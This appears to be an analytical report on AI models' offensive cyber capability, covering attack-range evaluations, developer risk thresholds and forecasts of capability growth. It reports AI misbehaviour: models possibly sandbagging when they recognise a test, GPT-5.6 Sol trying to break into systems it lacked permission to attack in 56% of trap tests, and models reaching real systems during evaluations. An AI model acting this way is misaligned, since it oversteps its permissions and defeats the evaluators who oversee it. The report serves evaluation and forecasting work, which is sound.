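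| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs | Median of 42.6 hours and $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | Median of 15.4 hours and $168 |

Each run on The Last Ones could use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The first version of Mythos Preview completed three of its ten runs and averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the seven failed runs must have reached about step 18 on average. An attacker who got that far into a real network could do damage. The later version's result comes from The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. It may not reflect a real improvement, because with ten attempts each, two equally good models with success rates near 50% would differ by at least as much as these two versions did about a quarter of the time.

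A failed evaluation can also be misleading. The first version of Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI points out that this doesn't necessarily show the model is bad at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck in the part of the range made up of ordinary office computers.

The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Astra models on Zero Energy is far too large to be luck. The result shows that GPT-6.2 Astra could find its own way through a fairly well-secured network. It doesn't prove that the model always succeeds, since a model with a 78% success rate would win 12 times out of 12 about once in 20 such tests. AISI says the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen in its ranges before. Constantin reports that AISI's chief executive,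 Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

Neither range had active defenders. AISI says The Last Ones also lacked defensive software and did not penalize the model for actions that would have triggered alerts. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that Zero Energy had stronger security controls but no security team monitoring it. A setup error also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, so the published times and costs may be too low.

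The test had no defenders, so whether its result would hold at a real company depends partly on how quickly that company reacts. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about a quarter of the 58 hours that Capita needed to isolate one computer, so it would have finished long before a company that slow reacted. A company that noticed the first suspicious action and met a one-hour response target would have intervened less than a fifth of the way through even the quickest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes. We don't know how early the model would have set off an alarm, or whether it would have acted more cautiously if alarms had mattered.

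AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results therefore don't reflect what the models do in public use. Turning the safeguards off is the right way to measure capability, but someone attacking through an OpenAI account would first have to get past them. A worm also can't carry a hosted model such as Astra with it, so neither range's results directly measure what self-contained malware can do.

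### Model, harness and budget

Guan and colleagues argue that earlier evaluations missed the danger of small open-weight models because they tested them with weak harnesses. They name four studies, including CyberSecEval 3 by Wan and colleagues at Meta (August 2024) and an evaluation by Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind (March 2025). They summarize these two as finding that leading models solved about half of the easiest puzzles and failed the harder ones. Chen and colleagues (July 2025) tested 17 models and put them all in the "green zone" for cyber risk because none completed a whole attack against state-of-the-art defenses. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained the company's open-weight model to be as dangerous as they could make it, but it still fell short of a hosted OpenAI model that the company considered below its threshold for high risk.

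The worm doesn't contradict all four. Its model came out in 2025, so CyberSecEval 3 could not have tested it. Chen and colleagues asked whether a model could beat strong defenses, and FakeCorp had none, so their conclusion and the worm's success can both be right. The worm poses a more serious challenge to Wallace and colleagues, who looked for the worst case mainly by giving the model further training. The Toronto team left its model unchanged and worked on the harness instead. If a good harness can add more capability than further training does, evaluators who rely on training could judge a model safe too early. But nobody has compared the two methods on the same model and the same network.

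Other studies provide good evidence that the harness matters. Guan and colleagues cite Incalmo, a system by Singer and colleagues that succeeded in 37 of 40 practice networks after its developers reorganized the harness around the stages of an attack. They also cite ARTEMIS, by Lin and colleagues, which outperformed nine of ten professional testers on a live network. Both used large hosted models. Wei and colleagues worked with a smaller, 32-billion-parameter model and improved its performance by over 40% with better prompts and some extra training. This took eight hours on one high-end GPU, or the equivalent, which many criminals could afford.

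Guan and colleagues go further and say that harness design, "not raw model capability", is the binding constraint. Their results don't support a claim that strong. Most of the worm's failed exploits came from the model's coding errors, which they expect better models to avoid. They say that a simple harness "fails rapidly", but the paper's main text gives no success rate for one on FakeCorp, so we can't separate the harness's contribution from the model's. Zero Energy provides some evidence against their claim. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra completed the task in every run that finished, presumably with much the same harness.

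Results also depend on how many tokens a model is allowed to use. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress on The Last Ones when it reached the 100-million-token limit, and expects that it would have gone further with more. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI's estimates of how long a hacking task models can complete assume a limit of 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of the limit on the range. A model that looks weak under the smaller limit could therefore look dangerous under the larger one.

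The original evaluation on The Last Ones also used a fairly standard harness, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Attackers who spent months building a specialized harness might do better. The average of 16 steps for Claude Opus 4.6 is therefore best read as what the model achieved with that harness and allowance.

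Malware also faces different resource limits from those in evaluations. Someone who rents a hosted model pays by the token, but the $168 cost of a median attack on Zero Energy would deter almost no criminals. A worm running on stolen hardware has no token charges, but it is limited by the speed of the captured machines and can run only until somebody switches them off. A useful evaluation of such a worm would measure how much it achieves per hour on the hardware it is likely to find. Tests that report only a success rate at a token limit don't provide this.

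### Where developers draw the line

The large AI companies use test results to decide how closely to guard a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for hacking ability. A model is "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a "High" model.

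A model reaches the "Critical" level if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. At this level OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well, even if it does not plan to release the model.

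Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model reached the cyber threshold if it could help with high-impact attacks enough to add harm on a severe scale. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no formal cyber threshold. It listed the ability to enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks as requiring investigation, because the company had not yet worked out where the threshold should be.

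These definitions call for different evidence. Google DeepMind's definition is about uplift, so a trial like RAND's would address it directly. OpenAI's is mostly about automation, which a range measures better. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that AI might give human attackers an enormous boost before it automates their work. The 2025 extortion campaign shows what this could look like, since a person was still directing the model during the break-ins.

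OpenAI also aims its framework at much larger disasters than most malware causes. It defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. NotPetya caused more than $10 billion in damage, well short of that level. OpenAI says its other safety measures cover lesser harms, but a model below the framework's thresholds could still run a worm that ruins individual companies. And no developer's framework restrains an attacker who has already downloaded an open-weight model.

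### What triggered the first Critical rating

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, which was still in development. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes this to expert assessments and internal evaluations from the preceding days. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September it concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to be rated so highly. The evidence it described included the exploit benchmarks, the attack through the browser, and a set of flaws in a hardened operating system that Astra combined to gain full control.

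That evidence is strong on whether Astra can find and exploit new flaws without help, but weaker on whether it can do so in "many" critical systems, since the examples come from browser software and one operating system. Zero Energy later provided evidence on the other way to qualify as Critical, a complete attack on a well-protected network. Constantin reports that AISI said its results supported OpenAI's rating. But a simulated network is an imperfect substitute for a hardened target that someone is defending.

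OpenAI deserves credit for treating uncertainty as a reason to act. Under its framework, any single round of testing gives a lower bound on what a model can do, because better harnesses may appear later. If they do, the company can add safeguards to a hosted model. A lower bound is much less reassuring for an open-weight model, because nobody can add safeguards once people have copies.

The framework bases decisions on the "totality of available evidence", which can include real attacks, but it doesn't specify how they count toward a rating. The evidence OpenAI published for Astra's rating came from tests. The July break-in at Hugging Face influenced OpenAI's safeguards instead, which is reasonable because Astra was not involved in it.

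A successful field case shows that a model and harness worked against a real organization with real defenses, which a cyber range can't show. It doesn't show how often they failed first or how much the people behind them contributed. An absence of known cases is very weak evidence that models lack the capability, because agent-run intrusions leave few traces. Developers could therefore reasonably let a well-documented attack raise a model's rating, but not let a year without known attacks lower it. Evidence from attacks also comes too late to protect the organizations already attacked.

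### When a model recognizes the test

A model might perform worse in a test than in a real attack because it realizes it is being tested. OpenAI includes this under "sandbagging", which it defines as responding to evaluations in a way that differs significantly from behavior under real conditions. Under its framework, evaluators should either find a method that overcomes the problem or assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. Practice networks may be fairly easy to recognize, since they tend to lack the clutter that employees create through daily use.

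A model can pretend to be unable to write an exploit. This casts more doubt on low scores than on high ones, because a model can't fake an exploit that works. High scores can still mislead if the model saw the answers in training or used a shortcut in the test, such as the leftover progress that one agent used in RAND's follow-up study.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI tested whether models would take shortcuts by giving them very difficult or impossible tasks alongside tempting security systems that they had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to get into those systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never tried. OpenAI interprets this as a sign of better alignment, meaning that Astra is more inclined to respect its limits. That may be right, but a model that recognized the trap would also have left the systems alone. Repeating the test with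 traps of varying obviousness could help distinguish the two explanations. If Astra avoided only the obvious traps, recognition would be the better explanation.

### Tests that would tell us more

Evaluators most need ranges with working defenses. In April 2026 AISI said it planned to build some with active monitoring, software that detects intruders on individual machines, and a response while the attack is under way. Sperisen and colleagues also say that evaluations must go beyond puzzles and passive, vulnerable systems. Evaluators using such a range should report how far the model got before the first alert and how much further it got before somebody acted on it. They could then vary the response time, and might find that a model succeeds against a company that responds in 58 hours but fails against one that responds in an hour. That would be far more useful than a single pass or fail.

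Small open-weight models need testing with strong harnesses, since the NCSC already sees attackers combining the two, as Martin reports. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing a model in isolation understates the risk, and that evaluators should measure the model together with its harness, tools and degree of autonomy. Booz Allen sells cyber services, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the evidence from the Toronto worm also supports it. Evaluators could run each small model with both a simple and a strong harness, at several budgets, and repeat the tests when harnesses improve. Some results might have to stay confidential, because a public ranking would show criminals which model to download.

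Measuring the human effort that AI saves would also help. A randomized trial like Aguirre and colleagues' could give people with and without AI the same practice network and record how many hours of skilled work each group needed per machine compromised. Those hours would have to include time spent building the harness, checking the model's claims and fixing stalled runs. Without such figures, it is hard to interpret estimates like Anthropic's of how much of the work Claude did in the 2025 espionage campaign.

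More realistic tests need stronger containment. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (eWeek, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded to its own incident by tightening its test environments, restricting its models' network access and pausing a planned training run. Outside organizations that test its models could undo these precautions if their own security is weak, and OpenAI said it would recommend security controls to them.

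Guan and colleagues recommend that independent experts review the containment of such experiments separately from the science, and that the experiments meet minimum requirements for network isolation, monitoring and shutdown. Containment can make a test less realistic, because a model that can't reach the internet can't look up new information as an attacker's agent would. The Toronto team avoided much of this problem by blocking all outside connections but giving the worm stored copies of the software it might download.

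## How should forecasts of offensive capability change?

The length of hacking task that AI can complete doubles about every five or six months, according to the latest published estimates, and some models released since April 2026 have beaten that trend. Public reports of attacks lag months behind the models, so forecasts based on known attacks will tend to be too low. But harm may not grow as fast as capability, because it also depends on what attackers choose to do and how quickly defenders respond.

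### Capability, adoption and harm

A capability forecast is about what a model could do if someone competent used it for an attack. An adoption forecast is about how many attackers will use it and for which parts of their work, and a harm forecast is about what victims will lose. Capability, adoption and harm changed at different speeds during 2026. OpenAI's models went from failing every attempt at the AI Security Institute's hardest practice network to completing it every time. Attackers also adopted agents quickly, but security companies disagreed about whether attackers were exploiting more software flaws than a year earlier.

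Suppose that agents let criminals attack ten times as many organizations, while better monitoring cuts the success rate from 2% to 0.5%. Successful break-ins would then rise by a factor of 2.5, instead of the factor of ten they would rise by if defenders did nothing. Even a forecaster with perfect information about the models could therefore be wrong by a factor of four if they knew nothing about the defenders.

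### Time horizons

Most capability forecasts now use the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. METR uses this method for software engineering, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes METR's data, which cover 228 tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve relating success to task length and finds the length at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-4's horizon was four minutes. The horizon measures difficulty, so the model may take much more or less time than the person would.

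AISI applies the same method to hacking, but usually asks for 80% success. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. If horizons grow exponentially, the horizon after *t* months is

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

where H0 is the horizon at the start and *d* is the doubling time in months. Starting from 16 minutes, a doubling time of eight months gives a horizon of 45 minutes after a year, and a doubling time of 4.7 months gives 94 minutes. Both doubling times come from AISI, which made the first estimate in November 2025 and the second in February 2026. In three months, the one-year forecast had doubled.

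Two other sets of estimates cover hacking. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) found that the best models then available could complete six-minute tasks about half the time. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, later ran a study with ten professional security experts, summarized in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

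| Source | Models covered | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters | Up to mid-2025 | 50% | About 5 months |
| AISI, first estimate | Up to November 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
| AISI, second estimate | Late 2024 to February 2026 | 80% | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus Research | Since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research | Since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months |

AISI's estimate of 4.7 months stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. This range doesn't capture all the uncertainty, because AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest, and only six tasks take a person eight hours or more.

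The token budget may matter even more. Lyptus Research's estimate for the best models rose from about three hours to 10.5 hours with a larger budget. This roughly 3.4-fold increase equals about ten months of progress at Lyptus Research's own doubling time. Two forecasters could therefore disagree by most of a year about when models will reach a given level just because they allowed different budgets.

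Evidence from outside hacking gives some support to the faster estimates. AISI calculates that METR's horizons for software tasks have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024.

The bigger problem is that the test is now too easy for the best models. The longest task in AISI's set takes an expert 12 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even with AISI's small token budget. We therefore can't tell whether its time horizon is slightly above 12 hours or far above. The published doubling times describe progress up to early 2026, and AISI would need longer tasks to measure anything newer.

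An exponential curve can also stop fitting. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* found that the time a person needs for a task is a fairly good guide to how hard it is for AI, but that the relationship bends for tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes. If hacking tasks have a similar bend, steady progress could appear to change speed as models pass through that range. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a reason to expect a real slowdown. In its model, the growth rate of horizons is proportional to that of computing power, so if growth in computing power halved, a doubling time of 4.7 months would become 9.4 months. The forecast is too slow if AI speeds up AI research enough to keep progress going without more computing power, which the model assumes won't happen.

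### Seven months ahead of trend

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 benchmarks, most of them tests of writing exploits, into one index. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months) and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

The same formula converts a lead in months into a ratio of horizons. A seven-month lead means a horizon 2^(7/d) times as long as the trend predicted, where d is the doubling time in months. That factor is 2.8 with AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months and 2.3 with Lyptus Research's 5.7 months. With AISI's doubling time, Epoch AI's interval for the lead gives a factor between 1.6 and 6.8. The conversion is valid only if a month's lead on the index corresponds to a month's lead in time horizon, which nobody has checked.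 The factor also doesn't measure how many more attacks would succeed.

The right forecast depends on whether the seven-month jump was a one-off. If it was, the forecast for a year later should be multiplied by 2.8 and the slope should stay the same. If the doubling time also fell, for example to three months, the horizon a year later would be about 7.7 times what the old trend implied. AISI said it couldn't yet tell which was happening.

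The result applies to exploiting flaws, and Epoch AI was much less sure about progress in discovering them. Serious flaws recorded at 21 large organizations, some of which used Mythos Preview on their own software, rose to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to that work, so much of the increase might have come from more spending on the search. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned, the model found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Anyone who forecast discovery from the count of flaws would have credited the model with an effect that was partly due to the spending.

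### How long before an attack becomes public?

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, so most attackers could not simply start using it. Several delays separate a result like Epoch AI's from a public report of a similar attack, and we have measurements for only some of them.

| Delay | Example | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Spread to open-weight models | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched older hosted models | 4 to 7 months |
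| Adoption | Attackers began using the ARTEX framework | About 1 month |
| Deployment | A criminal planned, built and ran the credential theft that Google reported | Under 6 hours |
| Detection | No reliable public measurement | Unknown |
| Publication | Anthropic's espionage case; PROMPTFLUX and HONESTCUE | About 2 months; about 5 months |

These delays add up to seven to 13 months for an attacker who depends on open-weight models, if detection takes no time. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, frontier horizons would grow by a factor of 2.8 to 6.8 in that time. An attacker with an account for a hosted model skips the first delay, which leaves three to six months. These totals are probably too short, because they leave out detection time and come only from published cases, and the slowest cases have not been published yet.

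The first delay, the lag between frontier and open-weight models, has been shrinking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at six to 10 months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, performed about as well on short tasks as a hosted model from that February, but on practice networks it only matched one from November 2025. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) calls the remaining gap real but narrowing. With a lag of four to seven months, open-weight models can handle tasks between a third and just over half as long as those frontier models can handle.

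If the lag holds for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, an open-weight model will match it between August and November 2026. AISI warned that its results might not extend to a jump that large. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, shows why. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and its American counterpart, found that Kimi K3 got halfway through The Last Ones on average and completed it once in ten attempts. But it did not achieve the most serious kind of exploit on any of 41 browser flaws, while the best hosted models did so on an average of 20. Kimi K3 had nearly caught up with the models of early 2026 in attacking a weak network but was much further behind in writing exploits, so a single lag for "cyber capability" would hide an important difference.

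Hosted models caught up with each other much faster. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) notes that by the end of the same month, a second developer's model had scored 71.4% on AISI's expert tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos. It argues that restricting one model gives defenders more time against particular exploits for particular products than against the general level of skill.

A model with open weights may also be too large for malware to carry. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives Kimi K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, the model would fill 18 GPUs, whereas the Toronto worm's model needed only one of the same size. A criminal can rent that much hardware, but a worm is very unlikely to find it in an office. AISI's lag therefore applies to agent-run intrusions. Forecasts of self-contained malware need a separate estimate of how long it takes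 before a model that fits on one GPU can match a frontier ability, and nobody seems to have published such an estimate for hacking.

Attackers with access to an open-weight model may still lack the skill to use it well. Lawfare judged in 2026, before Kimi K3 was released, that such models were speeding up the work of expert attackers, but that an attacker couldn't just ask one to run a whole campaign.

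### Removing hacking from the training data

Moonshot tried to lengthen the first delay when it made Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3. In October, Baptista's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that the company had reduced the model's offensive abilities amid growing fears of AI-driven attacks. Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from both the model's training text and its practice environments, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026). The company said it didn't want to release open weights that would extend the absolute limit of what AI can do in hacking.

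The filtered model scored 81% on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting flaws, and a version without the precautions scored 90.5%. The precautions therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the earlier Kimi K3 scored only 33%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Filtering therefore removed about a sixth of the new model's potential gain over Kimi K3 (9.5 of 57.5 points).

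The two releases were just over three months apart. If progress between them was steady, the filtering set back the model's hacking ability by between two weeks and a month, depending on whether one measures the gain in percentage points or in odds. This is a rough estimate from one test, with scores near the top of its scale, and stricter filtering might achieve more. The result fits AISI's suggestion, reported in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, that hacking skill may be a by-product of general improvement in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A company that keeps improving those will probably improve the model's hacking too, unless it gives up some coding ability.

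Forecasters should therefore count filtering as a short delay for now. Whether that delay lasts depends on how easily someone with the weights could train the missing knowledge back in, which Moonshot's scores don't measure.

### How did earlier forecasts do?

In its May 2025 assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, the NCSC made one of the more testable forecasts. It said AI would almost certainly increase attacks on systems with known, unpatched flaws and shorten the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation. Google's count of exploited flaws and VulnCheck's timing data suggest that attacks did increase and the time did shorten, but they don't show how much AI contributed.

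According to the same assessment, fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027, and skilled people would stay involved. With less than a month left, this prediction has roughly held for known attacks. exploit_agent came closest, but it is only known to have automated initial access, and exploiting flaws that already have patches may not count as "advanced". The prediction would have failed as a forecast of capability, given GPT-6.2 Astra's results on Zero Energy. In British intelligence assessments, "unlikely" means a probability of roughly 25% to 35%, so even a clear counterexample would have been only moderately surprising.

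The Atlantic Council's *Hacking with AI* (2024) broke offensive capability down by phase of attack and type of attacker. This makes it harder to give a single score, but it is a better approach because AI has helped much more with some phases than others. The users Anthropic banned were about ten times as likely to seek help with building tools as with lateral movement.

AISI didn't intend its doubling times as predictions, but anyone who had used them that way would have underestimated progress twice. The February estimate was shorter than the November one, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. In July 2025, Peters estimated a doubling time of about five months, which looks better in hindsight, although he used different tasks and a lower success rate.

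One likely reason that forecasts of attacks fall behind is that they start from what has already been observed. *Preparing for Threats to Come* (Greenberg, 2025), which introduced Google's forecast for 2026, explains that the forecast was built on trends and data the company was already seeing. This approach limits speculation, but it also means that a new capability may not affect the forecast until someone has used it in an attack and the attack has become known.

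Writing forecasts as questions with a date and a clear test would help prevent later arguments about what words like "advanced" meant. For capability, one could ask whether a model that fits on a single 80-gigabyte GPU will complete The Last Ones by the end of 2027. For adoption, the question might be whether two companies with separate evidence will document an intrusion in which an agent moved through a defended network without human approval.

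### A year of Google's assessments

Google's reports come closest to a continuous series by one observer. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group called malware that queries a model "nascent", said it was only starting to see such activity, and expected more. More families of such malware appeared, so the forecast was correct, but it was so vague that any likely outcome would have confirmed it.

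In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported on a tool whose sellers said it could create autonomous agents, but Google said it had no evidence of such capabilities in real attacks. Anthropic had described its espionage case three months earlier. Google may have been right about the attacks it had seen itself, but a reader who took its statement to cover all attacks would have been misled.

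By May Google was describing a move toward "industrial-scale application" of AI. Its Threat Intelligence Group had seen a suspected Chinese group use agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian security platform. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reported that in September both criminals and states were using AI to automate and scale up their attacks. Google still hadn't observed fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets. Ten weeks later it had found exploit_agent and, Otto reports, was calling the change a critical inflection point.

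Google's "not yet" statement from February held for three months, and the one from September held for just over two. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that such statements go out of date quickly. The change in wording doesn't measure how fast attacks grew. Google may also have become better at finding agents, and the November report might have been much more like September's if exploit_agent's operators hadn't left a server exposed.

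Like Google, the International AI Safety Report changed its tone. It discussed AI hacking largely as a hypothetical risk in 2025 and cited real incidents in 2026, according to foxphilip's *5 Takes on Mythos*.

### What can a few known cases tell us?

How much a few known cases should reassure us depends on how many we would expect to hear about. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a certain kind of attack is either common (100 a year) or rare (10 a year), and we start out thinking the two are equally likely. We then learn of exactly two cases.

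| Chance that someone finds and publishes an attack | Expected cases if common | Expected cases if rare | Probability that attacks are common, after two cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 5 | Almost 0 |
| 10% | 10 | 1 | 1% |
| 5% | 5 | 0.5 | 52% |
| 1% | 1 | 0.1 | 98% |

Bayes' rule gives the last column. In the 5% row, the chance of hearing about exactly two cases is 8.1% if attacks are common and 7.5% if they are rare. Since we started at even odds, the two cases raise the probability that attacks are common only from 50% to 8.1 / (8.1 + 7.5), or 52%.

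If attacks are likely to be detected, the same two published cases all but rule out the idea that attacks are common. If only one attack in 100 comes to light, they all but rule out the idea that attacks are rare, because ten attacks would hardly ever produce two published cases.

In practice we don't know the detection rate. If 50% and 5% seemed equally plausible, two cases would lower the probability that attacks are common from 50% to 41%. A real analysis would consider many more possible numbers of attacks and account for companies choosing which cases to publish, but the result would still depend mostly on the detection rate.

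A low count of model-calling malware in up-to-date security records would be fairly good evidence that it is rare. A low count of agent-run intrusions would be much weaker evidence, because they leave fewer traces. The same short list of known cases should therefore lower our estimate of how common model-calling malware is much more than our estimate for agent-run intrusions.

### Which indicators lead, and which lag?

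The earliest warning comes when a frontier model does something new in a test, particularly writing exploits for recent flaws or getting through a defended network. Scores for open-weight models come next, and they matter most for attackers who can't get or don't want a hosted account. New harnesses deserve the same attention, as ARTEX showed. For malware that carries its own model, forecasts should track the best model that runs on a single GPU, and later the best one that runs on an ordinary laptop.

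Signs of adoption change at about the same time as attackers' behavior. They include the requests that providers block, attempted attacks recorded by decoy servers, and the time between a patch and the first working exploit. Companies hold much of this data, so outsiders see it late. Named malware families and case reports appear later, and totals of victims or losses come last. We still need those totals, because testing a model can't measure how much harm attackers did with it.

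A new frontier result should change a capability forecast at once. It should change an adoption forecast from the date when attackers could plausibly obtain a similar capability, which in 2026 has meant months rather than years. The most useful leading indicator of harm may be how long organizations take to install an urgent patch or isolate an infected machine. If attackers keep getting faster and that time doesn't fall, harm could rise even without better models.
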